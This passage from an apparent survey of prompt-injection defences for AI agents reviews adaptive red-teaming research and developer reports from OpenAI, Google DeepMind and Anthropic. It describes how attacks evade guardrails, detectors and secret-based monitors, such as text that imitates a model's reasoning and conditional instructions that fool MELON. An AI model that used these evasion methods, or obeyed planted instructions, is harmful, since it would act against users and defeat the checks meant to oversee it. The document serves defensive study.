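The attacker then rewords the line, telling the assistant to move the remaining funds to an IBAN (an international bank account number). The new line contains neither of the rule's words, so it gets through. The owner widens the rule to block any file in which "transfer", "move", "send" or "pay" comes before "account" or "IBAN" with at most 40 characters between them.

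The wider rule stops both attacks, but it also blocks a genuine electricity bill containing the line "Please pay £84 to account 20317", because only eight characters separate "pay" and "account". If 45 of the customer's 50 bills contain a line like this, the assistant can pay only the other five.

| Text in the file | First rule | Wider rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded attack | Blocks | Blocks |
| Paraphrase with "move" and "IBAN" | Misses | Blocks |
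| Honest bill with "pay" and "account" | Allows | Blocks |
| Paraphrase with "settle" and "payee" | Misses | Misses |

The first rule is overfitted, which means it fits the recorded example too closely to catch other attacks of the same kind. Adding words will not fix this, because bills and attacks both ask for payments. They differ in whether the customer owes the payee money, which a text pattern cannot check.

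Slater's results show a similar trade-off. With only text patterns, the system blocked 279 of the 520 harmful requests and 5.0% of the harmless ones. With only similarity rules, it blocked 36 harmful requests and no harmless ones. Slater argues that a system needs both, but this claim rests on very few cases. Only one harmful reply reached the user in the run with text patterns alone, and two in the run with similarity rules alone.

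More sophisticated defences can overfit too. In *CoDeL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand so that they looked like a normal part of the user's work and took effect several tool calls later. They kept the attacker's goal, the location of the planted text and the targeted tool the same. Successful attacks against TSGuard, a separate guard program, rose from 4 of the 48 to 26. Against the detector PIGuard they rose from 7 to 16, and against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, from 3 to 10.

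### RvB: an attacker that responds to each repair

*RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), short for "Red Team vs. Blue Team", adds an attacker that responds to each new set of rules. The paper tests this approach on a chat model with a guardrail and on an ordinary web application. Neither target is a tool-using agent, although AI agents attacked and repaired the web application. Both experiments change only the rules or the application's code, without retraining any model.

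The chat model was Qwen2-7B, which they chose because its own safety training is weak. Its guardrail consists of written rules that GPT-4o-mini applies to each incoming message. A round has four steps:

1. An attacking program takes harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and disguises them to get past the current rules. It can make up to 30 attempts per request.
2. GPT-4o-mini looks for patterns that the successful attacks share and writes more general rules against them.
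3. The new rules join the existing ones.
4. The defending system tries the updated guardrail on harmless messages, three for each harmful one, to find out whether the rules have become too broad.

The attacking program then starts again on the updated guardrail. Over four rounds, the attack success rate (the share of requests for which at least one attempt worked) fell from 100% to 55%. Successful attacks took an average of 11.1 attempts in the last round, up from 1.5 at the start. False alarms stayed close to zero.

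A guardrail that fails on 55% of harmful requests is still weak. The extra attempts may be more useful to an owner, who could notice or limit repeated tries from the same account. Huang and colleagues measure each round's attacks against the previous round's guardrail, so the 55% describes the rules after three repairs. They did not test the rules from the fourth repair against new attacks by the same program.

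The final rules were also tested on attacks from earlier rounds and from outside collections. Later guardrails blocked more of the attacks from every earlier round, so there was no sign of forgetting. This is less surprising for a list of rules than for a retrained model, because adding a rule leaves the earlier ones in place. The outside test used 100 prompts from four other collections. On the JailbreakBench prompts, the share blocked rose from 96% to 99%.

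The initial guardrail already blocked 96% of these fixed prompts, even though the adaptive attacker had got every request past the early rules. That starting figure is more informative than the gain. The outside prompts were new to the defence, but no new attacker revised them to get past it, so they are a much easier test. The reported false-alarm rate may also be too low, because the harmless messages came from the same sets that the system used to check its rules. Huang and colleagues did not measure benign utility on a wider set of tasks.

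In the other setting, the target was a pharmacy management program with ten known vulnerabilities. An attacking agent broke in and reported the faulty file, the code responsible and the cause. A repairing agent then rewrote the code and restarted the program to check that it still ran. By the fifth round, the repairs had fixed nine of the ten vulnerabilities and the program remained usable. A comparison system that made repairs without the attack reports disabled part of the service in up to 60% of cases, while RvB never did.

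This suggests that a precise account of an attack helps the repairer avoid breaking other things. The final check used the same attacking agent as the earlier rounds, and the check on ordinary use covered only server errors and missing pages, not subtler faults. The 90% figure comes from only ten vulnerabilities in one program, so it is not a reliable estimate for other software.

### CoER: training the attacker and the agent together

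In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a tool-using defending agent against each other, starting both from the open model Qwen3.5-9B. They changed the agent's weights instead of adding rules around it, which an owner can do only if the model's weights are available for training.

The attacker first learns from 3,995 successful attacks by two larger models. It then plays against the agent in simulated tasks. Whenever the agent reads from a source that the attacker controls, the attacker writes the text that the agent sees. The attacker has access to the target tool call and the agent's public actions, but not to the agent's system prompt or reasoning. If the first text fails, the attacker can use the agent's next actions to write a different one later in the same run.

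After each run, ordinary code checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded. The agent's reward is

- 1 if it completed the task and the attack failed
- −0.2 if it did not complete the task and the attack failed
- −1 if the attack succeeded, whether or not it completed the task.

If S is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task and resists the attack, and A is the attack success rate, the average reward is

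S − A − 0.2(1 − S − A) = 1.2S − 0.8A − 0.2

An agent can't get a good score by refusing to work. It scores −0.2 if it abandons every run, compared with 0.66 if it safely completes 75% of its tasks and falls for 5% of attacks.

### Why CoER keeps earlier opponents

Suppose the attacker starts with fake messages from the bank's administrators. The agent learns to ignore them, so the attacker switches to fake error reports. If the agent now trains only against the latest attacker, it no longer sees fake administrator messages, and the weight changes that help it ignore fake error reports may weaken its resistance to the earlier attack. The attacker could then return to its old method and succeed, and the two sides might repeat this cycle without the agent becoming any safer.

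CoER saves copies of the attacker and the agent during training and keeps up to four old versions of each in use. In training runs with an attack, the current attacker faces the current agent 40% of the time. The current agent faces an old attacker in 25% of these runs, and the current attacker faces an old agent in another 25%. The other 10% use fixed attack texts. Using old versions keeps earlier attack methods in the agent's training and discourages the attacker from relying on a weakness that only the latest agent has.

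Training against old opponents had a small measured benefit. The agent trained without them fell for 338 of 1,187 attacks. Letting it face old attackers, which was meant to prevent forgetting, reduced this to 332, and keeping old versions of both the attacker and the agent reduced it to 313. Each figure comes from a single training run, and a difference of six cases could easily be chance. The comparison also does not measure forgetting directly, because it did not replay each old attacker separately.

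### CoER against familiar and unfamiliar attackers

Training the agent and the attackers against each other was not enough to make the agent secure. In a final stage, Zhang and colleagues ran the saved attackers against two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and kept the runs in which these models completed the task and resisted the attack. They then trained the agent to imitate 5,760 successful runs, about 15% of which contained no attack.

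The main test used official AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, which were not in the training set, but its attacker came from CoER's own training. A separate test on the AgentLAB benchmark used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the attacker, pursuing types of goals that CoER had not trained on. GPT-5.4 could rewrite a failed attack once.

| Version of the agent | Attack success, CoER's own attacker | Attack success, GPT-5.4 on AgentLAB | Benign utility |
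|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.3% | 37.4% | 77.9% |
| After training against the attacker | 25.8% | 15.8% | 79.2% |
| After imitating stronger models | 0.2% | 14.1% | 80.5% |

The final stage almost eliminated successful attacks by the familiar attacker but barely helped against GPT-5.4. The earlier stage's improvement did carry over to GPT-5.4. The agent may have adapted to patterns in the attacks from CoER's own attackers, but AgentLAB also differs in its goals and the form of its attacks, which could also explain the result. The share of AgentLAB runs in which the agent completed the task safely also rose, from 37.8% before training to 77.1% at the end.

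The attacks used to collect the examples also matter. The finished agent fell for 0.25% of attacks by CoER's own attacker when the stronger models had faced the saved attackers during collection, and 9.0% when they had faced fixed attacks, with everything else the same.

InjecAgent's fixed attacks were also absent from training. Their success rate fell from 7.5% to zero, and from 22.7% to 2.0% for versions that added an instruction to ignore earlier instructions. These tests used new attack texts, but no attacker adapted them.

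Zhang and colleagues also gave four saved attackers two attempts each on the main test cases. At least one attempt succeeded in 4.97% of cases, so the agent was still vulnerable to attackers it had effectively trained against. In another test, they froze the finished agent and trained one of the old attackers further against it. The attack success rate never rose above 0.59%. This low rate is encouraging, but an attacker that almost never succeeds gets little reward to learn from. A different attacker, or one that starts by imitating successful attacks on the finished agent, might do better.

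Benign utility fell in some settings, which the overall figure doesn't show. In a separate run of the ordinary tasks, the agent completed 80.9% both before and after all the training, but its results fell from 15 of 16 tasks to 11 in banking and rose from 7 of 20 to 12 in shopping. A bank would care more about the banking figure than the average, though 16 tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

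### A stronger attacker can train a weaker defence

CoER's poor result against GPT-5.4 raises the question of which attacks an agent should train on. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that training on attacks from the more successful attacker can leave a model more vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks. The study used two attack programs against Qwen3-4B and trained a separate copy of the model on each program's successful attacks. PISmith succeeded in 68.75% of its attempts and RL-Hammer in 33.39%. The strongest of three unfamiliar attacks later succeeded in 47.5% of cases against the model trained on PISmith's attacks, but in only 27.5% against the one trained on RL-Hammer's.

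He and colleagues attribute this partly to repetition. An attack program that finds one successful trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, gets more reward by rewording it than by looking for another. Thousands of such attacks may teach the agent to resist only that trick, much as the first rule in the banking example stopped only one wording. Both programs are designed to encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in the text or the randomness of word choice, so a paraphrase can count as something new.

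PIPETTE instead breaks successful attacks into reusable strategies and gives its attacker extra reward for successes that the known strategies don't cover. The agent then trains on the collected attacks, with feedback on individual words and tool calls as well as on the outcome of the run. CoDeL, which alternates attack and training like CoER, rewards a different kind of novelty, attacks that the agent follows only after several normal-looking steps.

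He and colleagues tested the finished agents with adaptive attackers not used in training, including TAP, the search method from the second section. These attackers succeeded in 0% to 10% of AgentDojo cases across three models, and benign utility stayed close to that of the untrained agents. The detector DataSentinel was also trained against a simulated attacker, and outside researchers have since attacked it with their own methods.

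## What developers report about agents in use

The repair cycles in the previous section ran on research systems, but according to He and colleagues, companies also commonly combine an automated attacker with training on the attacks it finds. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published an account of this work on their own models and products. Developers can see things that outsiders cannot, such as hidden reasoning and attacks on real users. But they choose which results to publish, and outsiders can rarely repeat their tests.

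### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. The agent could view web pages, click and type for the user, including in accounts where the user was signed in. In December, OpenAI sent Atlas users a security update after its own tests found a new class of prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the company searches for such attacks and what it does with them.

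The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the choices behind the successful ones more likely. OpenAI chose this method because harms such as an unwanted bank transfer take many steps, and the attacker finds out only at the end whether it has succeeded. The attacker can practise before it commits to a final text:

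1. It proposes an injection, such as the wording of an email.
2. A simulator runs the target agent as if the agent had come across that text during its work.
3. The simulator returns the full trace, including the agent's reasoning as well as its actions.
4. The attacker revises the text in the light of the trace and runs the simulation again.

OpenAI reports that this attacker steered agents through harmful tasks that took tens or hundreds of steps. Some of its strategies had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in reports from outsiders.

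OpenAI does not show users the agent's full reasoning. An outsider whose planted email fails may see only that the agent carried on with its task. The reasoning can show whether the agent recognised an attack, thought the instruction irrelevant, or meant to follow it and lost track of it. The attacker would need to revise the email differently in each case, so one who can read the reasoning should waste fewer attempts. OpenAI calls its access to the reasoning an "asymmetric advantage" that improves its chances of finding an attack before outsiders do.

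OpenAI's post does not compare the attacker's results with and without access to the target's hidden reasoning. The experiment by Kang and colleagues in the second section supports the idea that this access helps, since their attacks were less successful when the target's reasoning was hidden. OpenAI also lists white-box access to its models among its long-term advantages, but the attacker it describes works from traces, and the post does not mention gradients.

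### Three routes from an attack to a repair

In an example from OpenAI, an attacker plants an email in a user's inbox telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Some time later, the user wants an out-of-office reply and gives the agent the job of writing it. The agent finds the planted email while working, obeys it and sends the resignation letter, and never writes the reply.

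One response is to train the agent on such attacks, prioritising those that currently succeed. The agent should learn to ignore the planted instructions and finish the user's task, in this case writing the reply. The December update included a model trained this way.

OpenAI also uses the traces to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's context and the safeguards in the rest of the system. In the resignation case, a monitor could compare the outgoing letter with the user's request, or the browser could hold the letter until the user approves it. OpenAI tells users that its agents should ask for confirmation before certain important actions, such as sending an email, but it does not say whether that safeguard was active in the demonstration.

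OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes one such safeguard, Safe Url, but does not link it to a particular finding by the automated attacker. Safe Url checks whether the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, it either asks the user to approve the transmission or blocks it. In Atlas, it covered page visits and bookmarks. OpenAI argues that filters on incoming text usually miss well-developed attacks, because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie, so the system must also limit the damage when an attack works. Safe Url would probably not have stopped the resignation letter, because it went to the user's own employer.

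The third route begins with attacks in the wild. OpenAI looks for the techniques that outside attackers use, imitates them in its own tests and changes its defences accordingly, so the loop depends less on which attacks the automated attacker can find. The December account gives no example, but the later post describes an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email was written to look like a routine follow-up about a staff restructuring, and the attack worked in half of the tests with one particular user request.

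### No before-and-after figures for Atlas

The December account gives no attack success rate from before or after the update, so readers cannot tell how much safer the agent became. Tech Digest reports that the updated safeguards detected and blocked the resignation attack, but that an OpenAI spokesperson declined to say whether the safeguards had measurably reduced successful injections. Blocking a known attack is a weak test, since the first text rule in the banking example also blocked a known attack but then missed a paraphrase of it.

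The account gives no figure for benign utility either. An agent that has learned to distrust emails might ignore an instruction that the user wanted it to follow, and the update could have made this more common.

OpenAI has not published a later retest of the update, and outsiders can no longer run one. International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reports that Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026 and that OpenAI moved many of its features to an extension for Google's Chrome browser. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in June that the security firm LayerX had bypassed the guardrails of several AI browsers, including Atlas. Atlas therefore still had weaknesses six months after the update, though this does not show whether they had become harder to find.

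### GPT-Red, OpenAI's 2026 attacker

The closest thing to a follow-up is OpenAI's work on GPT-Red, an attacker it presented in July 2026. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) let the attacker change a single tool result or a few unprivileged files. It usually has the user's latest message and can test its attack on the target a limited number of times. After an attempt, it sometimes receives the target's full trace and often receives the target's token probabilities.

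GPT-Red and several defending models trained against each other, much as in CoER. In early trials with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow type of attack. Training against many defenders with different strengths gave it an incentive to find each one's weakness. OpenAI used roughly as much computing power for this training as for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model.

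GPT-Red learned to write planted text that imitates the target's reasoning, so the target mistakes the attacker's instruction for a conclusion it has already reached. In chat tests, GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of these attacks, while GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%. Access to a model's hidden reasoning probably makes that reasoning easier to imitate. But Wallace and colleagues note that other researchers discovered this kind of attack around the same time, so a developer's lead over outsiders may be short.

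OpenAI's post *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios taken from a public competition, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-Red's training explains only part of the gap, since GPT-5.5 without that training roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did much better once it could query the target.

The post also gives a failure rate of 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red's direct injections, which come through the chat. Indirect attacks matter more for a browser agent. In the competition's scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6, which was tested without the other safeguards that a finished product would have. In tests with strong attacks and kinds of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Grading errors may account for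 some of those failures, and one of the tests used only the attacks that had worked most often.

These figures compare successive models, which differ in more than their training on attacks, and they do not measure the Atlas update. GPT-Red trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. It could revise its attacks on GPT-5.6, but further training against that model might have made it a stronger attacker. OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary capability, including on tasks that test for excessive refusals.

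### Google DeepMind's measurements on Gemini

Google DeepMind published more detailed measurements seven months before OpenAI's Atlas account. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) attacked Gemini 2.0, used successful attacks to train Gemini 2.5, and then attacked the new model. Newer models have since replaced both, but the results are still useful evidence on how to test a fix.

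In the published scenarios, the conversation already contains a private detail, such as the user's passport number. The user then asks for a summary of an email or calendar invitation that contains the attacker's text. The attack succeeds if the model sends out the private detail with a second tool call. The attacker does not know the detail or the conversation, so one text has to work in many conversations. The team scored each text on conversations not used to develop it and reported the best text's success rate.

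Three automated methods searched for these texts:

- Actor-Critic has one model write attacks and another suggest improvements, guided by the probability that the target will make the harmful call.
- Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain demand and keeps those that raise this probability.
- TAP is the tree search from the second section. Here its score depends on how many edits separate the target's response from the harmful call, so it needs only the target's output.

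In every scenario, at least one attack method succeeded against Gemini 2.0 without defences in over 70% of test conversations. A highly successful attack text cost less than $10 to produce.

The team built training data by pairing thousands of successful attacks with safe responses. It generated the responses by adding a warning not to reveal private information, and kept only those that ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. The team trained Gemini 2.5 on these pairs and with reinforcement learning. The training data covered the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table shows attack success rates for stealing a passport number.

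| Method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The report's average reduction of about 47% is measured in percentage points, and about 60% of it comes from Beam Search alone. A real attacker would choose the method that works best, and training gave almost no protection against the strongest attack on a tool it had not covered. TAP still succeeded in 94.6% of the calendar conversations.

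In a static test, Shi and colleagues replayed attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 on Gemini 2.5, using five tools that were absent from the training data. The success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness without adaptive attacks.

The Google DeepMind team also combined the training with a runtime defence, placing the warning they had used to prepare the training data after the untrusted text. TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario fell to 6.2%. But the warning alone had already held it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection seems to have come from the warning. The warning could also interfere when a user wants to share private information. The team suspects that it works well against these simple attacks, which need only one harmful call, and might do worse against longer ones.

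The team found no noticeable loss of general performance, citing Gemini 2.5 Flash's competitive score on LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes between chatbot replies. That ranking does not measure benign utility in tasks that use tools. The report also does not compare Gemini 2.5 with a version that was not trained on attacks, so other differences between the two generations may have affected the results. The team thinks Gemini 2.5's greater capability partly offset the training's benefit, especially against TAP.

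### Anthropic's browser agent, tested twice

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the success rate of attacks on its browser agent, a Chrome extension, from 23.6% to 11.2%. In November, it published results for an improved version. It had trained the model on prompt injections in simulated web pages and rewarded it for refusing them. Classifiers also scanned all untrusted content and adjusted the agent's behaviour when they detected an attack, while human testers kept looking for new weaknesses.

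The attacker in the November test combined techniques that had worked before and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, then a new model, 8.0% of attacks succeeded without safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones.

These rates appear to be shares of individual attempts. Each is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so 1.4% means about 30 to 45 successes. Anthropic does not report the share of environments with at least one successful attack, which could be much higher. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the same model's failure rate on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 63% with 100.

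Anthropic later retested the November defences. *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, published after the release of Opus 5 in 2026, reports that Anthropic retired the original test because its attacks no longer worked on the newest models. The replacement test uses stronger attacks from professional red teamers.

| Test of Opus 4.5 | Model alone | With November 2025 safeguards |
|---|---|---|
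| Original test | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Later test with stronger attacks | 17.6% | 16.7% |

The safeguards stopped more than four-fifths of the otherwise successful attacks in the original test, but they made almost no difference in the later one. Anthropic also changed its grading method and the model's reasoning settings, so the two rows are not strictly comparable. Still, comparing the results with and without safeguards within each row suggests that the safeguards suited the attacks Anthropic already knew about.

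Anthropic now adds every new successful attack to a library used to train later models and safeguards. It reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in the new test with its current safeguards. The original 1.4% is a reason to be cautious about that result until someone tries newer attacks.

The developers also differ on whether people or automated systems find better attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that human researchers consistently outperformed automated systems at finding creative attacks. OpenAI's more recent results with GPT-Red suggest the opposite, but they come from a fixed set of scenarios. Wallace and colleagues accept that people may still find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

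### Does a faster loop raise attackers' costs?

None of the three developers claims to have solved prompt injection. OpenAI compares it to online scams and doubts that anyone will ever solve it fully. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave a similar warning that month, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind argue that defences are still worthwhile if they make attacks harder and more expensive.

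A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose an attacker spends C to find a working text, and n agents read it before the developer blocks it. If each attack succeeds with probability p and a success is worth V, the attacker makes a profit when

n × p × V > C

The calculation leaves out the cost of sending the text. Training can lower p and raise C, and a fast repair lowers n. Limits on what the agent can do lower V.

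With invented figures, if an attack costs $10 to find (C), succeeds on 90% of readers (p) and earns $20 per success (V), the attacker can expect a profit from a single reader. If p is halved to 45%, the attacker needs only two readers. If the search costs $10,000 and p is 2%, the attacker needs more than 25,000 readers, and a fix after the first 5,000 would leave the attacker with an expected loss of $8,000. A lower success rate may therefore deter few attackers unless new attacks also become expensive to find or quick to block.

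Of these accounts, the Gemini report has the most direct data on attackers' effort, because it gives the number of queries needed to find the best text. For TAP, the number fell from 2,700 on Gemini 2.0 to 2,160 on Gemini 2.5 in the email scenario, and from 4,320 to 2,160 in the calendar scenario. TAP's results therefore offer no evidence that the search takes more effort, but they don't prove that attacks became easier, since the new texts worked less often and the search may simply have stopped improving sooner. Beam Search, by contrast, failed completely in the calendar scenario.

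Attackers' tools also improve. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner, which collects attack strategies during training against some models and reuses them on others without further training. With about ten queries per test case, it succeeded in 53.3% of AgentDojo cases against GPT-5.1 and 40.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models date from 2025, but the method lets attackers use the results of one search against many targets. The code is public, so later attackers need not develop it themselves.

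Some critics would put more effort into limiting the agent's authority. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security says that red teaming can catch obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying problem. He wants much clearer boundaries on what agents may do and whose instructions they should follow. Such limits reduce V, which matters most when one success is valuable enough to justify an expensive search. The limits can also have flaws. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that researchers used pop-up windows to get around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which restricts outside connections, and that OpenAI then fixed the flaw.

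Developers could test the cost argument by publishing four kinds of data:

- the computing, queries and working time needed for a first success against each release, using the same attackers and at least one that the developer did not train against
- the dates when the internal attacker found each type of attack, when the repair reached users and when outsiders first used it
- the share of outsiders' attacks that the internal attacker had already found
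- the number of successful attacks per million real tasks, alongside benign utility.

The dates would show whether OpenAI finds new strategies before they appear in the wild, as it claims. The overlap between the internal attacker's findings and outsiders' attacks matters just as much. If the internal attacker mostly finds attacks that nobody else would have tried, fixing them quickly does little to make attacks harder for outsiders.

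## Tests of defences by attackers who adapt to them

Gemini 2.5 resisted most of the attacks that Google DeepMind had developed against its predecessor, but not the versions revised to target Gemini 2.5. In 2025, two research teams tested other people's defences in the same way, using attackers who could study each defence and work around it.

### Eight defences against an attacker with the weights

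Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) published the first of these tests in March, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They used 100 cases from InjecAgent. In half of them, the attacker tries to make the agent take a single harmful action, and in the other half, to make it find private data and send it out. One agent used the small open model Vicuna-7B with a prompt that explained how to call tools. The other used a version of Llama 3 8B trained to call them.

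The Vicuna agent faced eight defences:

- three detectors, namely a trained classifier, a language model that answers yes or no, and a filter that rejects improbable text such as strings of random characters
- four changes to what the agent reads, namely a warning, markers around tool results, a repeat of the user's request, and a paraphrase of the outside text
- further training of the agent's model on attacks that it had resisted.

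The Llama agent faced only six, because its message format already keeps tool results apart from the user's request.

The attacker had the weights of the agent and of the detectors, and used several versions of GCG, the gradient search from the second section. To get past a detector, a string has to steer the agent and fool the detector at the same time, so the search lowers a combined loss

L = α · L_attack + (1 − α) · L_detect

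L_attack is low when the agent is likely to call the attacker's tool, L_detect is low when the detector is likely to judge the text harmless, and α sets the balance between them. The attacker targeted the paraphraser by adding a second string that made the paraphraser reproduce the first one unchanged. Against the filter on improbable text, the attacker used AutoDAN, a related method that builds its string from left to right so that it reads more naturally.

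With no defence and no optimised string, the planted instructions worked in 56% of cases on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. Further training cut the Vicuna figure to 12%. Adapted strings succeeded in more than 50% of cases against every defence on both agents. The trained classifier flagged 61% of the plain attacks, but only 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

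Part of this rise comes simply from using optimised strings. To isolate the effect of adapting them to the defence, Zhan and colleagues also tested strings optimised against an agent with no defence. Against the filter on the Vicuna agent, these strings succeeded in 24% of cases, while strings adapted to the filter succeeded in 76%. On the Llama agent, the figures were 22% and 61%. Adapting the strings to the paraphraser raised success from 53% to 79% on Vicuna and from 8% to 54% on Llama.

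GCG did far better in this study than against Qwen3-4B in the ETH Zurich experiment, possibly because the two models here are older and InjecAgent tests only the agent's next one or two outputs. The strings steered the agent's first action but helped little with the second step of a data theft. The study did not measure benign utility or test defences in combination. Few real attackers would have the weights of both the agent and its detector.

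### Twelve defences and four ways to attack them

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported attacks on twelve defences. Their team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each of their attack methods repeats a loop, in which the attacker proposes texts, scores them, keeps the best and uses the results to write more:

- The gradient method was GCG, which they used against only one defence.
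- In reinforcement learning, an attacking model writes a text, sees the target's response and a score, and revises the text for five rounds. It runs 32 such sessions per case, and training adjusts its weights towards whatever scored well.
- In the search method, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts and a critic model scores the results from 1 to 10. The program stores the best texts of different lengths and styles, so that the search does not settle on a single trick. It can query the target up to 800 times per case.
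- In the human method, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

Eight of the defences protect agents that use tools, and the search and the competition both attacked these on AgentDojo. The search used 80 cases from the Slack, travel and office settings and left out banking, which the team considered less realistic. When the search attacked a detector, it also received the detector's confidence score.

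The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. The static attack is AgentDojo's stock message.

| Defence | Method | Benign utility | Static attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Markers that separate trusted from untrusted text | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% |
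| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | 73% | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Detector | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 58% | 0% | 89% |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that static attacks succeeded 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues mention a static success rate as low as 1% for Spotlighting, but that figure is for Spotlighting added to MetaSecAlign, where adaptive attacks succeeded 99% of the time. On Gemini, Spotlighting hardly stopped even the stock message.

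The two attack columns measure success differently. The static attack tries one text per case, whereas the search succeeds if any text works within 800 queries. Even with no defence, success on Gemini rose from 30% to 100%, so much of the increase in the other rows comes from a stronger attack and more attempts. The adaptive column is a better measure of what each defence adds. PIGuard stopped 29% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but it also stopped the agent from completing nearly half of its ordinary tasks. The other defences each stopped 11% or less of the attacks.

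The results were more mixed with GPT-5 Mini. The stock message never worked on it, with or without a defence. The search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence, 81% with Protect AI, 56% with Model Armor, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompts add no robustness, but the drop from 75% to 47% with Spotlighting does not fit that conclusion well. They also report that results vary a lot between runs, so chance may account for some of these differences.

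Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's goal as a routine step that the user's task required, much like the disguises VeriGrey generated. These texts did not explicitly tell the agent to ignore the user.

### Defences that depend on a secret

MELON runs each task twice. The second time, it replaces the user's request with an instruction to summarise the tool results. For example, summarising a bill should not involve a payment, so if both runs propose the same payment, the instruction to pay probably came from the bill.

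The search beat MELON in 76% of cases on Llama 3.3 70B without any information about its design. By chance, it found texts that the agent obeyed only when the user's real request was present. Nasr and colleagues then simulated an attacker who knew the MELON paper and its code. The attacking model soon wrote conditional instructions that gave the agent something harmless to do if it was summarising, and success rose to 95%. The target and the search method stayed the same, so the increase is direct evidence of how much knowing a defence's design helps an attacker. The 19-point gain is a rough estimate, because it represents about 15 extra successes in 80 cases and the search's results vary between runs.

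DataSentinel also relies on a secret, in this case a word that it tells a language model to repeat while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the word, DataSentinel treats the text as containing an instruction that diverted the model. Its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks. However, the attacker trained by reinforcement learning found texts that redefined the assigned task instead of telling the model to abandon it. The model still repeated the secret word, so DataSentinel did not flag these texts.

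The DataSentinel test targeted a language model that sorts messages, not an agent. The attacker tried to make the model look for spam when its owner had asked it to judge the writer's mood, or the reverse. Three more of the twelve defences were tested without tools, two of them against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. None of these results measures how often an agent would take a harmful action.

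| Defence | Attacker's aim | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| RPO, an optimised system prompt | Jailbreak | 98% with reinforcement learning, 96% with gradients |
| Circuit Breakers, training on attacks | Jailbreak | 100% |
| StruQ, training on attacks | Make the model print a fixed phrase | Succeeded in every case tried |
| DataSentinel, a detector | Make the model do a different sorting task | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task, with every text undetected |

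### The human competition

Participants in the competition could see the user's task, the attacker's goal, and the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, which is more than an ordinary outsider could see. However, the organisers did not tell them that a defence might be in place. The participants beat all 40 challenges.

People and the search method both attacked 29 combinations of defence and model. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because the search had one run while up to several hundred people attempted each challenge. Three participants tried all 29 combinations. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

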